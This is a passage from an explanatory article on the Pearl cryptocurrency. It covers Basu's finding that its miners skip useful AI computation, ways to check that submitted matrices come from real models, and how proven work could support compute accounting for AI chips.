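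Basu concludes that the network, equivalent to about 320,000 graphics cards, does no useful AI computation. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, since it comes mainly from one program and from a pool with about 21% of the network's hash rate. But miners have a clear reason to skip the AI work, since Basu estimates that combining it with mining would reduce their hash rate by 10% to 30%. One miner described moving five graphics cards from an AI rental service to Pearl, believing the cards would still do useful AI work.

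Basu considered screening the matrices statistically. Random matrices have a flatter distribution of values than the matrices of real AI models, but a miner can imitate the real models' bell-shaped distribution with almost no extra work. The other options are to accept only matrices that paying customers submit, or to have whoever trained a model sign its matrices. A verifier would need something similar to signing. The prover could commit to the matrices, and the verifier could re-run a sample to confirm that they came from the declared model.

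Even then, a winning answer shows only that the chips did at least a certain amount of work. Compute accounting also needs an upper limit on their other work, because the protocol doesn't detect multiplications performed outside it. The verifier can get that limit by subtracting the proven work from the chips' capacity, which again requires a good estimate of k. Unlike re-running alone, winning answers count the multiplications the hardware performed, including recomputation, so they could help explain the gap between model and hardware operations.

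The puzzle also needs exact arithmetic, and Pearl uses small whole numbers. That suits inference, where companies often convert models to whole numbers for speed. Training mostly uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors would leave traces of the noise in the product AB.
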